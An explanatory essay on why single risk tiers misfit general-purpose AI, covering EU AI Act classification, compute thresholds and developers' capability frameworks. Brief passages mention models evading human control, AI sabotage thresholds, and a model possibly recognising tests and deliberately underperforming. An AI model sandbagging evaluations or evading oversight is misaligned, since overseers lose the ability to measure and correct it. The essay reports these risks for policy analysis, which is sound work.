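# Why single-label risk tiers misfit systems whose risk depends on context

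## What a risk tier is and why regulators use one

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories, such as "high risk", that determine which legal duties apply to an AI system. The best-known tiers are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes full effect in 2028. A company that wants to sell an AI product in Europe works out which tier the product falls into and follows the rules for that tier. This is fairly easy when a product does one job, but many AI products now do many jobs, some much more dangerous than others.

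Four organisations might use the same language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and answer questions. A cooking website uses it to suggest recipes, an office to summarise work documents, a company's recruiters to screen job applications, and an emergency call centre to sort incoming calls by urgency. A mistake on the cooking website usually leads to a bad dinner, though overlooking a nut allergy would be more serious. At the call centre, a mistake can leave someone with a heart attack waiting behind someone with a sprained ankle.

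No single tier suits all four of the model's uses. A "high" tier would subject the recipe service to testing and paperwork that make sense for ambulances. A "minimal" tier would leave the call centre with almost no duties. A middle tier would be too strict for the recipes and too lax for the calls. Better measurement would not help much, because the uses differ in risk and the model can have only one tier.

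The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced as *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to filter job applications or classify emergency calls. It does not include suggesting recipes or summarising ordinary office documents. But the tier has to attach to a product, and a company may well sell one assistant that does all four.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Article 3* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, so two people can agree on every fact about a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance and still disagree about which is the bigger risk.

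An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product that someone builds around it, including the interface, filters and instructions to the model. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and be used in many systems. If the four organisations each buy a different specialised product built on the same model, there are four systems to put in tiers, but if they all subscribe to the same general assistant, there is only one system.

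The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in its own work. The call centre is a deployer, but someone asking the cooking website what to do with leftover rice is not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Act's tiers depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Context of use means the circumstances in which somebody actually uses the system: the task, the users, the people affected and the safeguards in place. A provider can describe some of this in advance, but it can't know how tired the night shift is or whether anyone checks the output.

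In one European Commission example, a tool ranks job candidates for recruiters, who can overrule it. The Commission still counts the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, and a skewed ranking could push down or exclude groups such as women or candidates with disabilities. The same software would pose a smaller risk if a recruiter read every application and only glanced at the ranking afterwards.

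The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the marketing contradicts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption of high risk for broadly marketed multi-purpose systems, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but on this reading the all-purpose assistant in the example would be high-risk as a whole, even when used for recipes, unless its provider carefully excluded its use for hiring and emergency calls.

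### Tiers as an ordinal scale

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest covers prohibited practices, currently nine, such as social scoring. Next are high-risk uses, which are legal under strict requirements, followed by limited-risk uses, which mostly have transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses, which have almost no duties. General-purpose models have separate rules that depend on their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. The same briefing gives December 2027 as the date from which the high-risk rules cover listed uses such as hiring.

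Levels like these form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the size of the steps. The standard example is places in a race, where the runner in second place may have finished a hundredth of a second after the winner or ten minutes after. The five levels that the German Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, recommended for algorithmic systems in 2019 are also ordinal. They run from "zero or negligible potential for harm" through "some", "regular or significant" and "serious" potential to "untenable". *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) suggests that they may have inspired the EU's pyramid. Serious is worse than some, but the scale doesn't show how much worse, or whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. It therefore makes no sense to average tiers, for example by placing a system at level 3 because it has one use at level 1 and another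 at level 5.

A risk tier may be precise enough for a law. A legislator who wants to ban some systems, regulate others and leave the rest alone only needs to rank them by risk and choose two cut-off points. But people make a mistake when they treat the tier as a measurement and conclude that two systems in the same tier are about equally risky.

### Wrong in two directions

Under-classification means placing a system in a lower tier than it should be in, and over-classification means placing it in a higher one. The tier a system should be in can be judged by the classification rule or by the system's actual risk, and these two standards are easy to confuse. If the provider of the call-sorting tool files it as ordinary office software, the provider has broken the rule and under-classified the tool. If lawmakers had forgotten to list emergency calls, the same filing would be correct under the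 rule, but the tool would be just as dangerous.

Gil Gasiola, a legal scholar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes what happens when a firm puts a system in the wrong tier. If the tier is too low, the regulator fails to control the risks the law was meant to address, and the firm may face fines. If the tier is too high, the firm pays to comply with rules it didn't have to follow. Unclear criteria cause problems even before anyone makes a mistake, because a firm that can't tell which tier applies must either follow the stricter rules to be safe or take a chance on the looser ones.

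Lawmakers worry about classifying systems too high as well as too low. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to rewrite the Act's definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside certain regulated products is high-risk. They considered the old wording unclear and thought it might extend the high-risk tier further than the risks justified. Under the new text, software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

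### Why regulators want tiers anyway

Not all regulators use risk tiers. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding tiers with the voluntary guidance that the United States has so far favoured, and with the unenforced principles and classification tools of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But there is a serious case for tiers, and it begins with how much the word "AI" covers.

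The Act defines AI systems so broadly that the definition covers both the recipe service and the call sorter, along with a great deal of harmless software. The European Commission holds that most AI systems pose limited risk or none. A single set of duties would therefore be too strict for most systems or too weak for the dangerous ones. The Commission's *Recital 26* page gives the lawmakers' principle that rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". Risk tiers do this by assigning different duties to different levels of risk. They also help an authority with a limited number of inspectors decide where to send them, which should probably be mostly to higher-risk systems.

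Risk tiers also let firms know their duties before they launch. Gil Gasiola describes how a provider with a new product reasons. It asks whether the product is an AI system in the legal sense, then which risk level it belongs to, and that level determines the conditions for selling it lawfully. A company can do this at the design stage, when changing course is still cheap. If an official instead assessed each product's risks afresh, the answers might be more accurate, but they would come later and be harder to predict. An investor or a small firm may reasonably prefer a crude rule that it can read today.

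The last reason is that tiers reduce administrative work. Gil Gasiola distinguishes an abstract risk assessment, which the legislator carries out for a whole class of systems, from a concrete one, which covers a particular product. The legislator needs to do the abstract assessment only once. After that, a provider compares its product with a description, and an authority can check the comparison without repeating the analysis. Firms with the same kind of product also get the same treatment, which matters in law. Concrete assessments can correct mismatches in the abstract ones, but in his view they also make the scheme more complex and opaque, especially for the regulator, who may have to rely on what each firm reports about itself.

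An abstract assessment cannot account for every feature of a system or the specifics of the setting where people use it. Leaving out this detail makes tiers easy to apply and predictable. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk comes from the omitted details.

### What a single label assumes

A single label assigns a system one tier for everything it may be used for. This assumes that one category can summarise the system's risk well enough to decide which duties apply. The assumption works for many systems, such as a product that only sorts emergency calls. That product has one task and one main way of going badly wrong, so "high risk" describes it reasonably well. The assumption is weaker for a general assistant, which can be used for many different tasks.

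People raised doubts of this kind before the Act existed. In 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that proposed separating high-risk AI applications from the rest. The next day Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, complained that the proposal "clumsily attempts to bucket" technologies into two groups and said that the US preferred a "spectrum of sorts", according to the law firm CMS in *High-risk AI*. The Scottish Government argued in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* that some applications, such as a system for booking medical appointments, are risky in complex ways that depend on context, and that adding a list of especially sensitive purposes would still miss them.

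Kratsios objected to the small number of categories, while the Scottish Government said that risk may depend on things that no description of the application includes. A regulator could address one complaint and ignore the other. A label can go wrong in three ways, which need different fixes.

Much of the danger at the call centre depends on how many calls it takes, whether a trained dispatcher listens in, and what happens when the software fails at night. None of these is a property of the language model, and the provider's description may not mention them. A tier based on the model or on that description can therefore miss the risk, even if the person assigning it is careful and honest.

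Even when a label is applied to the right object, it may merge things that should stay separate. It may merge uses, as when recipes and emergency calls share a tier because one product handles both, or, less obviously, it may merge kinds of harm. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that slightly disfavours older applicants does a modest wrong to thousands of people, most of whom never find out, while a tool that sorts emergency calls may work well for years and then contribute to a death. Both are high-risk under the Act. Someone has to decide how much unfairness is as serious as a given danger to life, and the label does not show how they decided.

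The remaining problem is that tiers are coarse, even for a system with one use and one kind of harm. Two call centres might use the same sorting tool. In one, a dispatcher hears every call and treats the tool's ranking as a second opinion, while in the other the ranking alone determines which calls wait. The probability of a fatal delay could differ many times over between the two centres, but both belong in the same tier. Two systems with nearly equal risks can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so that one has a full set of duties and the other has hardly any.

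More tiers would help with the two call centres if someone looked at how each one works, but they would not help with the cooking website. A score from 1 to 100 for the whole assistant would still cover both recipes and ambulances, and anyone who wanted to know which it described would have to find out how the assistant was being used.

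## How the EU AI Act decides which tier a system belongs to

The EU AI Act requires the provider to describe in advance what its system is for, and the tier depends largely on that description. The provider works through a series of checks, from whether the Act applies to whether the provider must tell people they are dealing with AI. Hardly any of the checks involve estimating how likely or severe a harm is, because lawmakers made those judgments when they wrote the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

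Most of the detail on how to apply the high-risk checks comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it needs to write down why.

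### Scope and bans

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed formula that adds up invoices doesn't qualify. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a provider sells one system to both the police and an intelligence agency, the European Commission counts it as high-risk when the police use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the agency has no duties as a deployer.

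The provider then checks Article 5, which bans nine practices. Some of the bans depend on where people use the technology. An employer may not use AI to read its employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the system is then high-risk and must meet strict requirements.

The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council had to write it to account for image generators that people mostly use for harmless pictures. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce the banned material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.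 A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to produce the banned material.

Good filters therefore keep an image generator legal when it might otherwise be illegal. This seems a sensible way to regulate a product with many uses, because the provider can comply by dealing with the dangerous use. In the high-risk tier, by contrast, good safeguards help a provider meet the requirements but don't normally move its system out of the tier.

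### Regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under this article if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council clarified that some outside assessments don't count. For example, a wireless device that needs one only because it might cause radio interference isn't high-risk for that reason.

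Two systems in this tier can be subject to quite different requirements. The same amendments moved machinery to a section of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028. An AI safety component in a factory robot can be high-risk under the AI Act even though nearly all the requirements for it come from another law.

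### Listed uses and the exit

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system can be used in one of these areas without being high-risk, because only the listed uses count. For example, the entry on emergency services does not cover booking medical appointments because, as the European Commission explains, this has nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies. The Scottish Government had given appointment booking as an example of a risk that depends on context.

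Human supervision does not change a system's tier. The European Commission reasons that a person who checks the output doesn't alter what the system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system anyway. The call centre's system therefore stays in the same tier even if a dispatcher hears every call.

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies:

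- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

In the European Commission's reading, a system is exempt from the high-risk tier if it meets any one of the conditions, even if some risk remains, and there is no separate test of how large the risk is. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, on the principle that the system must not materially influence a decision. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding probably doesn't, because the label is already a judgment about the case. Regulated products can't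 use the exemption, however small the risk.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring. The tool could count as detecting patterns in past decisions, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who did the interviews.

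The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk tier. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, using a form that the Parliament and Council shortened in 2026. An authority can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

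### Transparency duties and the pyramid

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July, as Piñeiro reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026).

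A system can be subject to both the Act's high-risk requirements and its transparency duties, because Article 50 leaves the high-risk requirements in force. The pyramid that the Commission and the European Parliament's research service use to illustrate the Act obscures this, because it suggests that each system sits on only one level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a chatbot. A shop that uses software to read its customers' emotions must tell them so, and the software is also high-risk.

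Treating transparency as a separate question would be more accurate, since a provider has to answer it whatever its system's risk tier. This makes the Act a little more flexible than a strict single label, but the expensive duties, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, still depend on whether the system as a whole is high-risk.

### The four uses

Suppose the cooking website, the office, the recruiters and the call centre each buy a separate product built on the same language model. The recipe product is not on any of the lists. If it is a chatbot, its provider may have to make clear that users are talking to a machine, but the Act requires little else.

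The office tool is not high-risk either, as long as it is meant for ordinary documents. That would change if the provider advertised it for summarising job applications and highlighting each applicant's strengths. The European Commission regards a tool that converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories as merely preparatory, but a tool that assesses how well candidates fit the job as high-risk. A tool that summarises applications could be either, depending on what its summaries emphasise and leave out.

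The recruiters' product is on the Annex III list, and it can't use the exemption because it ranks people by profiling them. Other hiring software is harder to place. In the European Commission's view, a tool qualifies for the exemption if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job.

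The call centre's product is high-risk too, and so is an assistant that only listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts the call-taker, who makes the decision. The European Commission says that a tool that transcribes unclear calls and picks out relevant keywords falls outside the listed use, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. This is a reasonable reading of the list, but a transcript that leaves out the word "unconscious" could also delay an ambulance.

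### When the duties apply

The providers of the recruiters' and call centre's systems don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards bodies published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

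| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
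| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for Annex I products (originally August 2027) |

The requirements can apply to very similar systems from different dates. For software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, they apply from August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, and from December 2027 if it isn't a medical device.

A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer choosing between two nearly identical hiring tools in 2028 could therefore find that only one has to meet the requirements, although both are high-risk.

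### How context enters the classification

A defender of the Act can use this procedure to answer much of the criticism of single labels. The procedure classifies each system by its intended purpose, which legally includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The four products have different duties because they have different purposes, which is the result that someone who thinks the risk lies mostly in the use should want. The procedure doesn't assign a tier to the language model they share, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, some of which depend on the computing power used in training.

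The guidelines contain many cases where nearly the same technology is classified differently. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport is outside the entry on remote biometric identification. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the European Commission considers it remote identification, which is high-risk or in some cases illegal. Software that estimates whether a company can repay a loan is not high-risk, while software that does this for a private individual generally is.

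This works well for specialised products, but the Act considers context only as the provider describes it before sale. The European Commission notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, so the conditions at a particular call centre can't affect its tier. If the provider describes a role for human staff, that role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

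### Products with many purposes

This way of assigning tiers works less well for an assistant sold for almost any task. The draft guidelines treat such an assistant as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, so the same assistant could fall into different tiers when sold by two companies. It would be high-risk if sold by a company that advertises it for every task in a business, but not if sold by one that limits it to drafting and searching in both its advertising and its terms. A recruiter who ignored those limits could do as much damage with the second company's assistant as with the first's.

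Classifying the whole assistant as high-risk may be less burdensome than it sounds, because authorities also consider the intended purpose when they judge compliance. A provider could reasonably spend most of its testing on hiring and very little on cooking. It would still have to document, assess and monitor the assistant as a high-risk product, and some providers will probably find it cheaper to exclude hiring uses.

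The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. Yet the European Commission is especially ready to include high-risk uses in the purpose of a broadly marketed system when its capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Presumably the Commission thinks that a use the provider never ruled out isn't misuse. This reasoning is slightly awkward because it lets a system's capabilities affect a classification that was supposed to depend on its purpose.

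ACT, a trade association for small software firms, asked the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) to confirm that a narrow product doesn't become high-risk because of the wider abilities of the model inside it. The draft guidelines already point in that direction for providers who describe their product's limits clearly. ACT also asked for practical guidance on documenting those limits, which is a fair request because the classification depends so much on the wording.

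### When a deployer changes the purpose

Suppose the office manager uses the document summariser to rank two hundred job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of that system, with all of a provider's duties. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The Act can therefore respond to a change of context after the sale.

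The office knows very little about the software, since it didn't train the model and may not know how it was tested. The European Parliament and Council tried to help in 2026 by spelling out what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. They also introduced fines for providers that don't cooperate. But the original provider doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

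A well-written exclusion can therefore keep the original provider's product out of the high-risk tier and also remove the provider's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The office then has the most duties while having the least information. This result is defensible, since a customer who disregards clear instructions has a weak claim to assistance. The original provider may still have to agree to share some information under another paragraph of Article 25, which covers suppliers of anything used in a high-risk system.

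BSA, a software industry group, thinks the draft guidelines make this worse. It argues that they split responsibility between the company that made a change and the original provider, which couldn't see or control the change, whereas Article 25 already names one accountable provider. BSA is probably right that a single responsible company is easier for regulators and users to deal with. But the original provider often knows best how the software fails, so making the company that changed the purpose solely responsible also has a drawback.

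It is also unclear how much it takes to change a system's purpose. A company that builds a recruitment service on top of a summariser has clearly done so, but it is less clear whether a manager who pastes job applications into a chat window has. ACT asked for examples that would keep ordinary configuration and fine-tuning from turning customers into providers. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Even with these guidelines, the manager may not know about the rule, and the authorities may never find out how the manager used the system.

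### Agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal it is given, often using other software. An office agent might book a meeting room one day and be asked the next to read forty job applications, choose five candidates and write to the rest. The provider has to settle the agent's intended purpose before selling it, but the user decides what it does each day.

The draft guidelines deal with agents mainly as combinations of parts. If the joint output of several AI systems materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system. It applies this to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by having one agent collect applications, another extract the qualifications and a third sort the results, and claiming that each does only a narrow procedural task.

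This closes a loophole, but it assumes that the combination has an intended high-risk purpose. For an agent that takes any instruction, the provider must use the rules for products with many purposes. It can accept the high-risk tier for everything, including booking meeting rooms, or it can exclude hiring and the other listed uses in its instructions. A written exclusion doesn't stop the agent from reading job applications. Building the agent to refuse such tasks would make the exclusion more credible, but the agent would have to recognise them. That is difficult when a user asks it to "tidy up this folder and tell me who looks promising", which is really a request to screen candidates.

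The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments add an Annex XIV, which gives "Agentic AI" a code, along with other emerging technologies. The codes show which types of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine, and do not affect an agent's risk tier.

### Fixed categories and legal certainty

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that a law truly based on risk would leave more room to assess individual cases.

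A provider whose system is on the Act's high-risk list can't escape the high-risk tier by proving that the risk is tiny, unless the system meets one of the Act's four conditions for exemption. An authority that finds an unlisted system very dangerous can't move it into the tier, although it has other powers to act against dangerous products.

The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year. It can add, amend or remove uses and adjust the conditions for exemption. New uses must fall within the eight existing areas, and the Parliament or the Council can block a change. These powers make the Act more adaptable over the years, but they don't help classify an unusual system that a provider wants to sell next month.

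The main reply to Ebers is that fixed lists give legal certainty. The classification is supposed to be the same in every EU country, which would be hard if dozens of authorities each estimated risk themselves. ACT's requests suggest that small firms value this certainty. The requests include a decision tree for what counts as AI, a flowchart for regulated products, and a guide to which of those products need outside assessment.

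The Act still leaves much uncertain, though. It required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by February 2026, but even the draft came three months late. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. After reading it, the provider of a tool that summarises job applications would still have to judge how much a summary influences its reader.

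## Labels given to the model itself: compute thresholds and capability levels

The EU AI Act's high-risk tier applies to products, but other schemes label the model itself, before anyone knows how customers will use it. The EU bases its label on the amount of computation used to train the model, and the largest AI developers base theirs on tests of what the model can do.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" to describe traditional safety engineering, which looks at a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that means the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced models, by contrast, is mostly "upstream", meaning it concerns dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs.

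### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish for a new model, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

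A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the threshold.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties add to the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models. They fall on the company that made the model, so a cooking website that uses it has no extra duties. The label would fit much worse if it also applied to every product that uses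 the model.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's test results, the kinds of input it handles and how many businesses use it. It can also change the threshold.

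Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. At that rate of efficiency gain, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, and neither new model would reach the threshold. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves the answers without adding to the training compute.

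The threshold can also cover too many models. The presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, but if those improve and the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a model just above it may be well behind them. The threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to examine more closely than for measuring how dangerous they are.

While the Act was still a draft, Natascha Gerlach of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, objected to regulating general-purpose models as such. Gerlach argues in *The case of the EU AI Act* that a model's seemingly limitless abilities may be daunting, but don't always mean high risk until someone knows where customers will apply them. This is right for hiring and medical records, the kinds of use the original draft addressed. It is less convincing for systemic risk, where lawmakers worry about what anyone who has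 the model could do with it.

### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI developers can test for dangerous abilities directly instead of inferring them from compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards to be in place before release. It defines a Critical capability as one that could open new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development as well.

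According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model.

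OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two models released in November, gives ratings that differ by category. The table compares these ratings with those of o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI rated under the 2025 framework.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
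| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

Each model has a profile of ratings, one for each category. A single label for Astra would probably have to be Critical, which would hide the fact that it got that rating in only one category. The profile is more useful because different abilities call for different safeguards. Filters for dangerous biology questions, for example, do little to stop a model from interfering with the company's own research.

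OpenAI released both models despite their Critical rating. Even the top level of this scheme requires stronger safeguards, whereas the top tier of the EU's pyramid is a ban.

The ratings also depend on judgment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't certain, partly because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor.

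Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, sets separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework a few months earlier, so the two companies don't use the same set of risk categories.

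### How Anthropic gave up labelling models

Anthropic started with something closer to a single label. Its first policy, in 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these as the safeguards required at each level of capability, but Anthropic also used the term for the models themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using it for models, to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for each level before its models reached the level below. It had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

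This is good evidence against a single ladder, since Anthropic designed the ladder and had reason to keep it simple. The company still uses the term ASL for sets of existing safeguards. For future models, it now prefers to describe the argument about risk that a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and the fourth covers automated research.

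The sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use the system. It applies to AI that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model without that access wouldn't meet it. Anthropic therefore calls the items on its list "capability or usage" thresholds. It expects this kind of use to arise first inside the major AI companies, and its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses harm from the company's internal use of its models separately from harm through customers.

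Anthropic's research threshold can be met even if no existing model meets it. It is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research staff at competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate seen without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met in a stock market filing on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a regulator looking for one label per model would find them confusing.

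The measurement was also very close to the threshold of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Nobody can measure AI progress to within 1.5 per cent, so it would be odd if much depended on whether the true figure was above or below 2.

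In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but said that this conclusion required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Following the stricter rule is sensible when a company can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on, and it makes the threshold's exact position less important.

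### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that efforts to certify models as safe are misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they wrote that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety without specifying a context.

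Phishing is their clearest example. An attacker sends an email saying that a project deadline is close and asking the reader to open an attachment. The attacker asks the model to write only the email, whose text is ordinary. The model never sees the malicious attachment, so it can't tell this request from thousands of legitimate ones. A developer that wanted to be sure its model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails.

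Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had fifty times the effect of false material. So even a model that never produced anything false would still be useful to propagandists. On a smaller scale, a model can't detect whether the essay it is writing is somebody's homework.

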